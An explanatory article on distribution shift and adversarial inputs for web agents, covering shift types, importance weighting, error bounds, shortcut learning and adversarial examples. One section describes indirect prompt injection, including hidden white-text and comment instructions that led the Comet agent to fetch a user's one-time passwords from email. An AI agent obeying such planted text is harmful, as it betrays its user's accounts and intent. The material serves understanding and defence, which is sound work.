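# Deliberately altered web environments and distribution shift in machine-learning models

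## What a distribution shift is and how a model reads a web page

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the mix of inputs and correct answers in a machine-learning model's training data and the mix in the data it is later used on. A model that does well on data like its training data can do badly after a shift, often with no outward sign of trouble. Shifts are routine on the web because site owners redesign pages, test variants on visitors and publish comments from the public. Occasionally, someone deliberately changes a page so that a model will misread it.

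The people most exposed are users of *web agents*, models that carry out tasks by reading web pages and clicking, typing or calling tools. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes products including Comet, an AI browser that Perplexity announced in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which followed in October. Because an agent acts on what it reads, misreading a page may lead it to buy the wrong thing or send a password to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

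### Distributions and expected error

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct answer to it. For a web agent, $x$ is the user's request together with what the agent receives of the current page, and $y$ is the right next action. A *distribution* $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each such pair. The *training distribution* describes the data the model learned from, and the *deployment distribution* describes what it meets in use. The *expected error* of a model $f$ is its average loss over a distribution:

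$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ scores a single answer. If it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $R(f)$ is simply the chance that the model gets a randomly drawn case wrong. A developer would like to know this number for the deployment distribution and can't compute it, because nobody holds all the pages an agent will ever meet. What the developer can compute is the average loss on $n$ examples already in hand:

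$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

A model's performance on the examples in hand is a good guide to its performance on later inputs only if both are independent draws from the same distribution. This is the *same-source assumption*, and most of machine learning relies on it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as the failure of this assumption, when the training and test distributions are no longer equal.

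Without that assumption, every method for coping with shift, and every formal bound on the error it causes, has to assume something else about what stays fixed. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* shows why with a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The model would then be wrong wherever it used to be right, and the pictures alone would not reveal the change.

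### Three types of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the correct answer for each input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a redesigned shop may move the search box and turn the menu into an icon, but the correct click on any given page is the same as before. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs, most of them modelled on successive eras of the web. The tasks and underlying data were the same in every design. Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, was trained on successful runs through the first design. It then completed 23.0% of tasks on that design, and 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on the second to fifth. Without this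 training, the same model completed 18.8% on the fifth design, so training on the first design had made it worse on the fifth. People completed 97.1% of the tasks whichever design they used.

In *label shift*, by contrast, the frequency of the answers, $p(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a model sorts pages into honest ones and phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and a criminal campaign raises the share of phishing from 1% to 20%. If a page's features are ten times as common among phishing pages as among honest ones, the chance that it is phishing rises from about 9% to about 71%. A model that learned the old rate will still let the page through. Real campaigns seldom change only $p(y)$, because criminals also create pages unlike any the model has seen, which changes $p(x\mid y)$ as well.

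*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, as in the cat-and-dog swap but on a smaller scale. Suppose the "Continue" button on a checkout page leads to an order summary. The shop later removes the summary, and the button now places the order. If a user asked the agent to stop before paying, clicking the button used to be right and is now wrong, though the page looks identical. Dive into Deep Learning treats concept shift as the hardest type to correct in a principled way. If the change is abrupt, the developer can do little better than collect new answers and train again.

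### Adversarial examples and poisoning

All of these shifts can happen without an attacker, but an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, write that adversarial examples arise at deployment time, after training has finished, and usually resemble the original input. Their examples include stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed-limit signs.

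Deliberately altering a web page often causes covariate shift, because the input changes while the right answer stays the same. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, an attacker chooses the inputs. If a model errs on 1% of pages drawn at random, an attacker who can find pages in that 1% and shows the model only those makes it fail every time. The model has not become worse, but its 1% error rate applies only to randomly drawn pages.

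In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters before deployment, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, also need a step after deployment. The attacker plants a pattern during training, then shows it to the finished model to trigger the bad behaviour. Altering a live page that an agent is about to read happens at deployment time and doesn't change the model's parameters. Once the owner restores the page, the next agent to visit reads a clean copy. The altered page could still poison a later model if a crawler collects it as training data.

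### One cycle of a web agent

An agent program calls its model repeatedly, once per cycle. Suppose a user asks for a kettle under £30 and the browser has a shop page open. The *state*, $s_t$, includes the contents of the basket, the shop's stock and the login, and the agent never sees all of it. The agent receives an *observation*, $o_t$, which is some rendering of the page. The model uses the request, the observation and its own earlier responses to write a response that names an action, $a_t$, such as clicking a particular button. The program extracts the action and the browser carries it out. This produces a new state, $s_{t+1}$, and a new page, and the cycle repeats.

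Ishmam and Marino use this formal scheme. The agent usually keeps only the latest page and what it wrote at earlier steps, because several full pages can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, or confuse it. The agent is scored only at the end, as a success or failure, with no credit for the steps that went well.

### One page, four views

The form in which an agent receives a page is its *page view*. Here is a scrap of the kettle page as HTML, the markup that the server sends to the browser:

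```
<!-- spring layout, variant B -->
<img src="k7.jpg" alt="Steel kettle, 1.7 litres">
<p class="pr-lg">£24.00</p>
<button class="btn cta" id="k7-add">Add to basket</button>
```

The browser also keeps an *accessibility tree*. Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, in *The Accessibility Tree*, describe it as a modified copy of the page's structure that the browser prepares for screen readers and similar tools, which announce each element's role, name, state and value. An agent might receive the same scrap as:

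```
image "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres"
text "£24.00"
[12] button "Add to basket"
```

A screenshot of the page is a grid of pixels showing a photograph of a kettle, a price in large type and a coloured rectangle with three words on it. Some agents read Markdown instead, a plain-text format that keeps the words, headings and links and drops most of the rest. The three views differ even in this short example. The comment in the first line appears only in the HTML. The description of the image appears in the HTML and the Markdown but not in the screenshot, and only the screenshot shows what the kettle looks like.

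On real pages, the accessibility tree is much smaller than the HTML. Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines in the accessibility tree. To fill in the field, the agent issues a typing action that includes the reference number from the second of those two lines.

Each view has weaknesses. Agents that work from screenshots struggle with small, crowded targets such as the days in a pop-up calendar. The accessibility tree depends on the site's own labelling, so a button without a name may be useless to the agent. If the tree doesn't record which element lies on top, the agent can also click on something behind an open dialog. HTML leaves little out, which helps only models that can handle the detail. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that the more capable models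 it tested did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker ones often did worse.

The size of a change also depends on how the model views the page. A redesign usually alters the pixels far more than the markup. In Ishmam and Marino's tests, one model's results varied by 7.4 percentage points between its best and worst design when it read HTML, and by 18.8 points when it worked from screenshots with numbered marks on the clickable elements.

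### Why a person and an agent may see different content

Some sites use *cloaking*, which means serving different content depending on who is asking. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists the usual signals: the name that the visitor's software declares, its network address, and whether it runs the page's scripts. To see how common cloaking is, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular sites with two clients that differed only in the declared name. One called itself Chrome and the other ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses. The ChatGPT-User client got the same page as the Chrome client on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. A client that called itself Firefox was refused on 0.5%.

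Much of this happens because sites suspect impostors. Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which works from an address that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. The researchers rarely found text written only for agents. Pages also change from one minute to the next because of rotating advertisements, timestamps and experiments on visitors. A comparison that ignores these changes would flag 7.2% of sites by chance.

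The other cause is that a person sees the rendered page while an agent may read the markup, so the two can take in different things even when the server sends them identical bytes. Chen and colleagues list the places where a page can contain text that people can't see: comments, image descriptions, page metadata, transparent or zero-size elements, and zero-width characters. Most such text is not malicious. In an example from *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a button below the visible part of the page may be available at once to an agent that reads text, while an agent that reads screenshots has to scroll to it. According to *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), the text version of a phone screen also includes hidden and off-screen elements.

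### Unfamiliar pages and hostile pages

An *indirect prompt injection* is text or an image that a third party places in content an agent will read, meant to make the agent follow that party instead of its user. It can work because the agent's model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain.

An injection can be placed in hidden text. Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, put instructions for Comet into white text on a white background and into HTML comments. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent fetched one-time passwords from the user's email. An injection can also be visible and look ordinary, such as a grammatical sentence in a customer review on a page laid out like thousands of others.

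Whether a page is unfamiliar to the model and whether somebody means harm by it are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | A shop page in a design from the training data | The same shop after a redesign, with new pop-up advertisements |
| **Hostile** | An ordinary review section in which one review tells shopping assistants what to buy | A page with an image that an attacker has computed, pixel by pixel, to mislead the model |

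Vassilev and colleagues likewise note that adversarial examples in general can come from inside or outside the model's training distribution. A defence against one problem can therefore fail to address the other. An alarm for strange-looking inputs would flag the redesigned shop but miss the review. Training on many more designs helps an agent find its way around the new shop, but doesn't teach it to ignore the instructions in the review. A filter for sentences addressed to an AI might catch the review, but wouldn't help an agent that can't find the search box.

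## Why low error in training does not carry over to changed inputs

Training adjusts a model until its average loss on the training examples is low. The developer then measures the model's error on a *test set* of labelled examples not used in training. Under the same-source assumption, the measured error is close to the expected error. With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence.

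A guarantee of low error applies only to the average over one distribution. A model can do badly on some kinds of pages and still have a low average error if those pages are rare in the test set.

### Average shift and chosen shift

Suppose that 95% of an agent's training pages use layout A, on which it errs 2% of the time, and 5% use layout B, on which it errs 40% of the time. On a test set with the same mix, its error is

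$$0.95\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.40=0.039$$

or 3.9%. The table shows what happens to the same agent, with no change to its parameters, when the choice of pages changes:

| Pages the agent meets | Share of layout B | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The training mix | 5% | 3.9% |
| A drift to equal shares | 50% | 21% |
| Someone always serves layout B | 100% | 40% |
| Someone serves only those B pages that the agent gets wrong | 100% | close to 100% |

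In an *average shift*, such as the drift to equal shares, the mix changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. The new error is still a weighted average of 2% and 40%, so it can't exceed 40%. In a *chosen shift*, someone picks inputs because the model gets them wrong. If they can choose only the layout, the 40% limit still holds, but if they can choose individual pages, the error can go higher.

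An attacker can search for failing pages by testing variants on a copy of the agent. If each variant in layout B had an independent 40% chance of fooling the agent, five tries would produce at least one failure 92% of the time, and ten tries 99%. Even in layout A, where the agent's error is 2%, 100 tries would produce one 87% of the time. Cutting that error to 1% would halve the harm from ordinary use but lower the attacker's chance only to 63%. However, variants of one page tend to succeed or fail together, so a real search may take longer or find nothing.

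### Correcting for a known shift

A developer who knows how the mix of pages will change can use *importance weighting* to predict the error after an average shift without collecting new answers. This method gives each example more weight if such inputs will be more common in deployment, and less if they will be rarer.

Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ be the probabilities of an input in training and in deployment, and let $L(x)$ be the model's expected loss on that input. Under covariate shift, $L(x)$ stays the same because the correct answers do. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ then gives

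$$\sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)L(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[w(x)L(x)\big]$$

where the weight $w(x)$ is the ratio $p_{\text{dep}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. The left-hand side is the error in deployment. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, which the developer can estimate from a test set already in hand. For the drift to equal shares, each A page gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each B page a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10. The weighted average comes to 21%, as it should.

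The same weights can be used in training. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proved that, with plenty of data, this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to fit the true relationship. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights shift its errors to where they matter least. If the model can fit the true relationship, ordinary unweighted fitting is best.

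Importance weights may make little difference to large neural networks because these networks are so flexible. In the experiments of *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), the weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded. For most of the ratios tested, from 256:1 to 1:256, networks trained for long enough ended up indistinguishable from unweighted ones. This is probably because a network that fits every training example has no errors left for the weights to shift from some examples to others.

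Importance weighting fails when deployment contains inputs that training never had. Suppose that deployment is 45% layout A, 45% layout B and 10% a new layout C. No test example uses C, so the weighted estimate counts only errors on A and B, which come to 18.9%. The true error could be anything from 18.9%, if the agent never errs on C, to 28.9%, if it always does. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that weighting gives the exact expected loss when the training distribution covers everything in deployment. Otherwise, it leaves out the loss on the missing inputs and gives too low a figure. Their method separates out the deployment examples that look unlike the training data and trains on them directly, which requires labelled examples from deployment.

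Inputs that are merely rare in training also cause trouble. If only ten of 10,000 test pages used layout B, a drift to equal shares would give each of those ten a weight of 500, and a few chance results would swing the whole estimate. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri gave a simple example in which large weights make learning fail. The training inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the deployment inputs, so the few outlying examples got enormous weights. Even with 5,000 examples and the exact weights, the classifier was wrong about half the time. At 0.75 times the spread, weighting worked.

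The developer can also get the weights wrong by overlooking a change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines changes that a human reader would notice but a language model doesn't pick up from the text. If the developer corrects only for the changes the model does pick up, its predicted performance after the shift can be too high.

### A bound on the error after a shift

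Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error after a shift that doesn't require the correct answers to stay the same. They call the training distribution the *source*, $S$, and the deployment distribution the *target*, $T$. For a model $h$ that chooses between two answers, and leaving aside sampling error,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

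Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the model's error rates on the source and the target. A developer can estimate the source error from an ordinary test set.

The middle term is half of a *divergence*, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that training could have produced. Take any two of them, $h$ and $h'$, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair gives:

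$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

Developers can estimate disagreement between models from unlabelled pages because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. They can approximate a divergence based on this disagreement by training a classifier to tell source pages from target pages. Higher classifier accuracy indicates a larger divergence between the two sets of pages.

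The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in $\mathcal H$ can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in $\mathcal H$ has low error on both, and training on the source alone can't be relied on to produce a model that works on the target.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

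Measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the target, because it includes an error rate on the target. It can be large even when the divergence is zero, as it is when the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped and the pictures stay the same. Every prediction that was right before the swap is wrong after it, and vice versa, so any model's source and target errors add up to 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. For a classifier that was perfect before the swap, the bound on target error is 0 + 0 + 1, or 100%, which is also its actual error.

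The bound can also be far higher than the true error. When the share of pages with layout B rises from 5% to 50%, half the divergence is 0.45 if some pair of models disagrees on exactly the B pages. Even with $\lambda$ at zero, the bound is then 3.9% + 45% = 48.9%, while the true error is 21%.

### Shortcuts

Training often settles on a model that fails after a shift even when a better one was available, which neither weighting nor the bound explains. A common reason is the *shortcut*, a feature that predicted the answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated one by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures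 with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their positions instead of their appearance.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would score equally well on a test set with the same arrangement, however large it is. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues, the rules based on shape and position never disagree on the source, but they disagree on half the pictures once position is random, so half the divergence is at least 0.5. $\lambda$ is zero because the rule based on shape works on both distributions, but the training data gave no reason to choose that rule over the others.

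Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but can miss a cow on a beach. They also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that did well at the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Collecting more scans from the same hospitals would not have removed this shortcut.

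A web agent can also learn many shortcuts that work only on pages like those it was trained on. If the button that completes a purchase is always the last orange one on the training pages, clicking the last orange button works as well as reading the labels. A redesign that changes the button's color or position can then make the agent fail, and an attacker who has noticed the habit can deliberately cause the same failure by adding another orange button after the real one.

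### What happened when researchers changed the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much accuracy models lose under even a tiny shift in their inputs. They built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

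The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the better models tended to lose slightly less accuracy. If a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models nearly regained their original scores.

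Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched the quality of the new images to that of the old ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed, but it is still good evidence that people who try hard to copy a distribution can miss by enough to change accuracy by several points.

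Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether existing methods for making models robust helped with such shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added noise, blur, fake fog or small adversarial changes, and others used unmodified photographs from new sources. Models that are more accurate on the original test usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers measured *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its original score. If models that score 80% on the original test typically score 69% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and then 72% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

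Robustness to synthetic changes mostly didn't carry over to natural ones. Among the models trained in non-standard ways, effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Video was a partial exception. Models trained to resist adversarial changes were steadier than expected across neighbouring frames, by 6.7 points on one dataset, but their overall accuracy was so much lower that they still did worse than ordinary models.

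Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small. On the new ImageNet images, it reduced an expected drop of 8.6 points to 7.5 in the best case. One model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement, so quantity alone was not enough. For web agents, this suggests that a good score on artificially damaged pages may not predict performance on real redesigns.

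Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that other researchers had selected because one model, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The images were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and models like it. A fixed set of one model's failures can therefore make a newer model look safer than it is, because an attacker would collect new failures from the newer model.

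### Current language and multimodal models

Today's models train on far more varied data than those ImageNet classifiers did. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), large-scale training has generally made models more robust to shift, but language models remain vulnerable to many shifts in real use. Hard cases include very long inputs and conversations with many turns. Web agents routinely face similar conditions, since pages are long and tasks take many steps.

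*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that process both images and text, warns that models that score well on everyday photographs may do much worse on charts, documents and software screenshots. It also describes tests in which someone edits a number in a chart so that the correct answer changes, but models often give the same answer as before. The equivalent failure for an agent that shops from screenshots would be missing a changed price.

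The problem is harder to measure for language models than it was for ImageNet. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that it is often unclear which text falls outside a language model's training distribution, and cites earlier arguments that many existing tests are too weak to show much about robustness. Tests that change one known thing avoid part of this difficulty. The clearest web example is still Ishmam and Marino's, in which a small model did much worse on later site designs than on the one it was trained on. A larger model might lose less, but the result shows that what recent language models learn can still depend on a particular design.

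### When the shift depends on the model

Importance weighting and the Ben-David bound both compare the training distribution with a deployment distribution that the developer can sample. If someone alters pages to defeat the model, the deployment distribution depends on the model, and pages collected before the attacker acted give the wrong weights and the wrong divergence. The relevant error is then

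$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of altered pages that the attacker could make from page $x$ and for which $y$ is still the right answer. The maximum assumes that the attacker finds the most damaging of them.

Spam filtering is an early example of this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models it as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the evidence from each word, which counts towards spam or legitimate mail depending on where the word is more common. The spammer knows how the filter works and can add up to 20 words, so picks those that count most strongly as legitimate. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the spammer made any changes and all 481 afterwards.

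The same filter performed well under an ordinary shift. When the researchers trained it on mail from a linguistics discussion list and tested it on a different collection, it did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. Its performance under this natural shift did not predict how 20 chosen words would affect it.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. It missed 93 of the 481 altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164. These results depend on the spammer behaving as predicted. Methods that only track gradual drift don't solve the problem, because the spammer's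 next change depends on the updated filter.

This game assumes that attackers know the filter completely, but they seldom do. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and developed efficient ways to learn enough about a simple filter to attack it. Keeping the model secret may slow an attacker down, but it isn't a dependable defence.

How far an attacker will go depends on the cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a game in which one player publishes a classifier $f$ and the other may change an input before submitting it. Acceptance counts as 1, rejection as −1, and changing $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$. The second player submits

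$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[f(x')-c(x,x')\big]$$

Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so the player makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

Their example is a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. Suppose it wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, each book costs 0.04, and families will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, families with as few as 51 books will qualify by buying up to 49 more, which costs at most 1.96. If it publishes a threshold of 149, families with 100 books will buy 49 more, but those with 99 would need 50, at a cost of 2, and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although families who already had between 100 and 148 books must buy more. An agent that ranks sellers by their number of good reviews has the same weakness,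 because sellers can buy reviews.

The school's solution works because the cost has a simple form: an amount that depends on the final state minus one that depends on the starting state. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method that comes close to the best achievable accuracy. They also tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where some changes defeat the spammer's purpose, such as removing the link to a malicious site. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers' estimate of the costs was inaccurate.

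Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a classifier that small adjustments would not improve, unless every problem in PLS, a large class of local-search problems, has a fast solution.

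## Why small deliberate changes can flip a model's output

An attacker doesn't have to find an input that a model already gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that image classifiers labelled correctly and made them fail with changes that a person could hardly see. For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$ chosen in advance, they searched for the change $r$ that minimises

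$$c\,|r|+\ell\big(f(x+r),l\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second falls as the wrong label becomes more likely, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. The search succeeded for every picture tested, on every network. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.65% of the brightness range.

Random changes affect a model's output far less than computed ones. On handwritten digits, computed changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly labelled. Computed changes also *transfer*, meaning they often work on models other than the one they were made for. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled another 20% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong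 as those alterations never fooled the second network, and noise nearly five times as strong fooled it only 5% of the time. Some changes transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. The overview *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports the main objection, that later work found dense regions of adversarial examples instead of isolated points.

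### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cause that needs no pockets. Take a model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the score is above zero. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the input, the score becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta$$

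Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most $e$. The score rises most if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le e} w\cdot\eta=e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=e\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the score moves by 10. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight 0.1 in size, the score would typically move by $e\,m\sqrt n$, or 0.1, which is a hundred times less. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, and a screenshot has millions.

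Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers build them that way to make training easier. To test this, they changed every pixel of an image by the same amount in a single step, each in the direction that increased the model's loss. With changes of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of digits that people could still read, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A simple linear model that told 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%. Training on randomly changed digits hardly helped, which fits the argument because random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out. The argument also explains why images altered to fool one model can fool another, since models trained for the same task should end up with similar weights.

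*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its main assumption. Many networks are linear within each of many small regions of possible inputs. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. The path between them instead crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the strict version, but a network can still be nearly linear overall if its behavior changes only slightly from one region to the next.

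### Features that predict well but break easily

The linear account doesn't explain why training gives a network those particular weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the weights pick up real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst change an attacker may make:

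$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is predictive but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust predictive features, since both reduce the loss.

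To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they chose a target class, altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and replaced the label with the target. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat would be labeled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained new classifiers on this data and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

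| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same target for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, what a person sees in a picture is unrelated to its label, so the new classifier must have learned mainly from the alterations. Fixed targets provide stronger evidence. If every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a classifier that recognises dogs by their shape will call every dog in the test set a cat. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from features in the alterations, which the classifier learned even though the visible features fitted the training labels perfectly.

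The features in this experiment kept predicting the answer on ordinary test pictures, unlike position in Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons example, which stopped predicting it once the shapes moved. Only a deliberate change breaks these features, so more test data from the same source won't reveal the weakness.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a model on adversarial examples to make it robust, then rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that model used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures resisted attack fairly well, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

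In reply, Gabriel Goh estimated that a small part of the accuracy with random targets came from robust features that leaked into the alterations. This leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, where robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. They don't transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing of value. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

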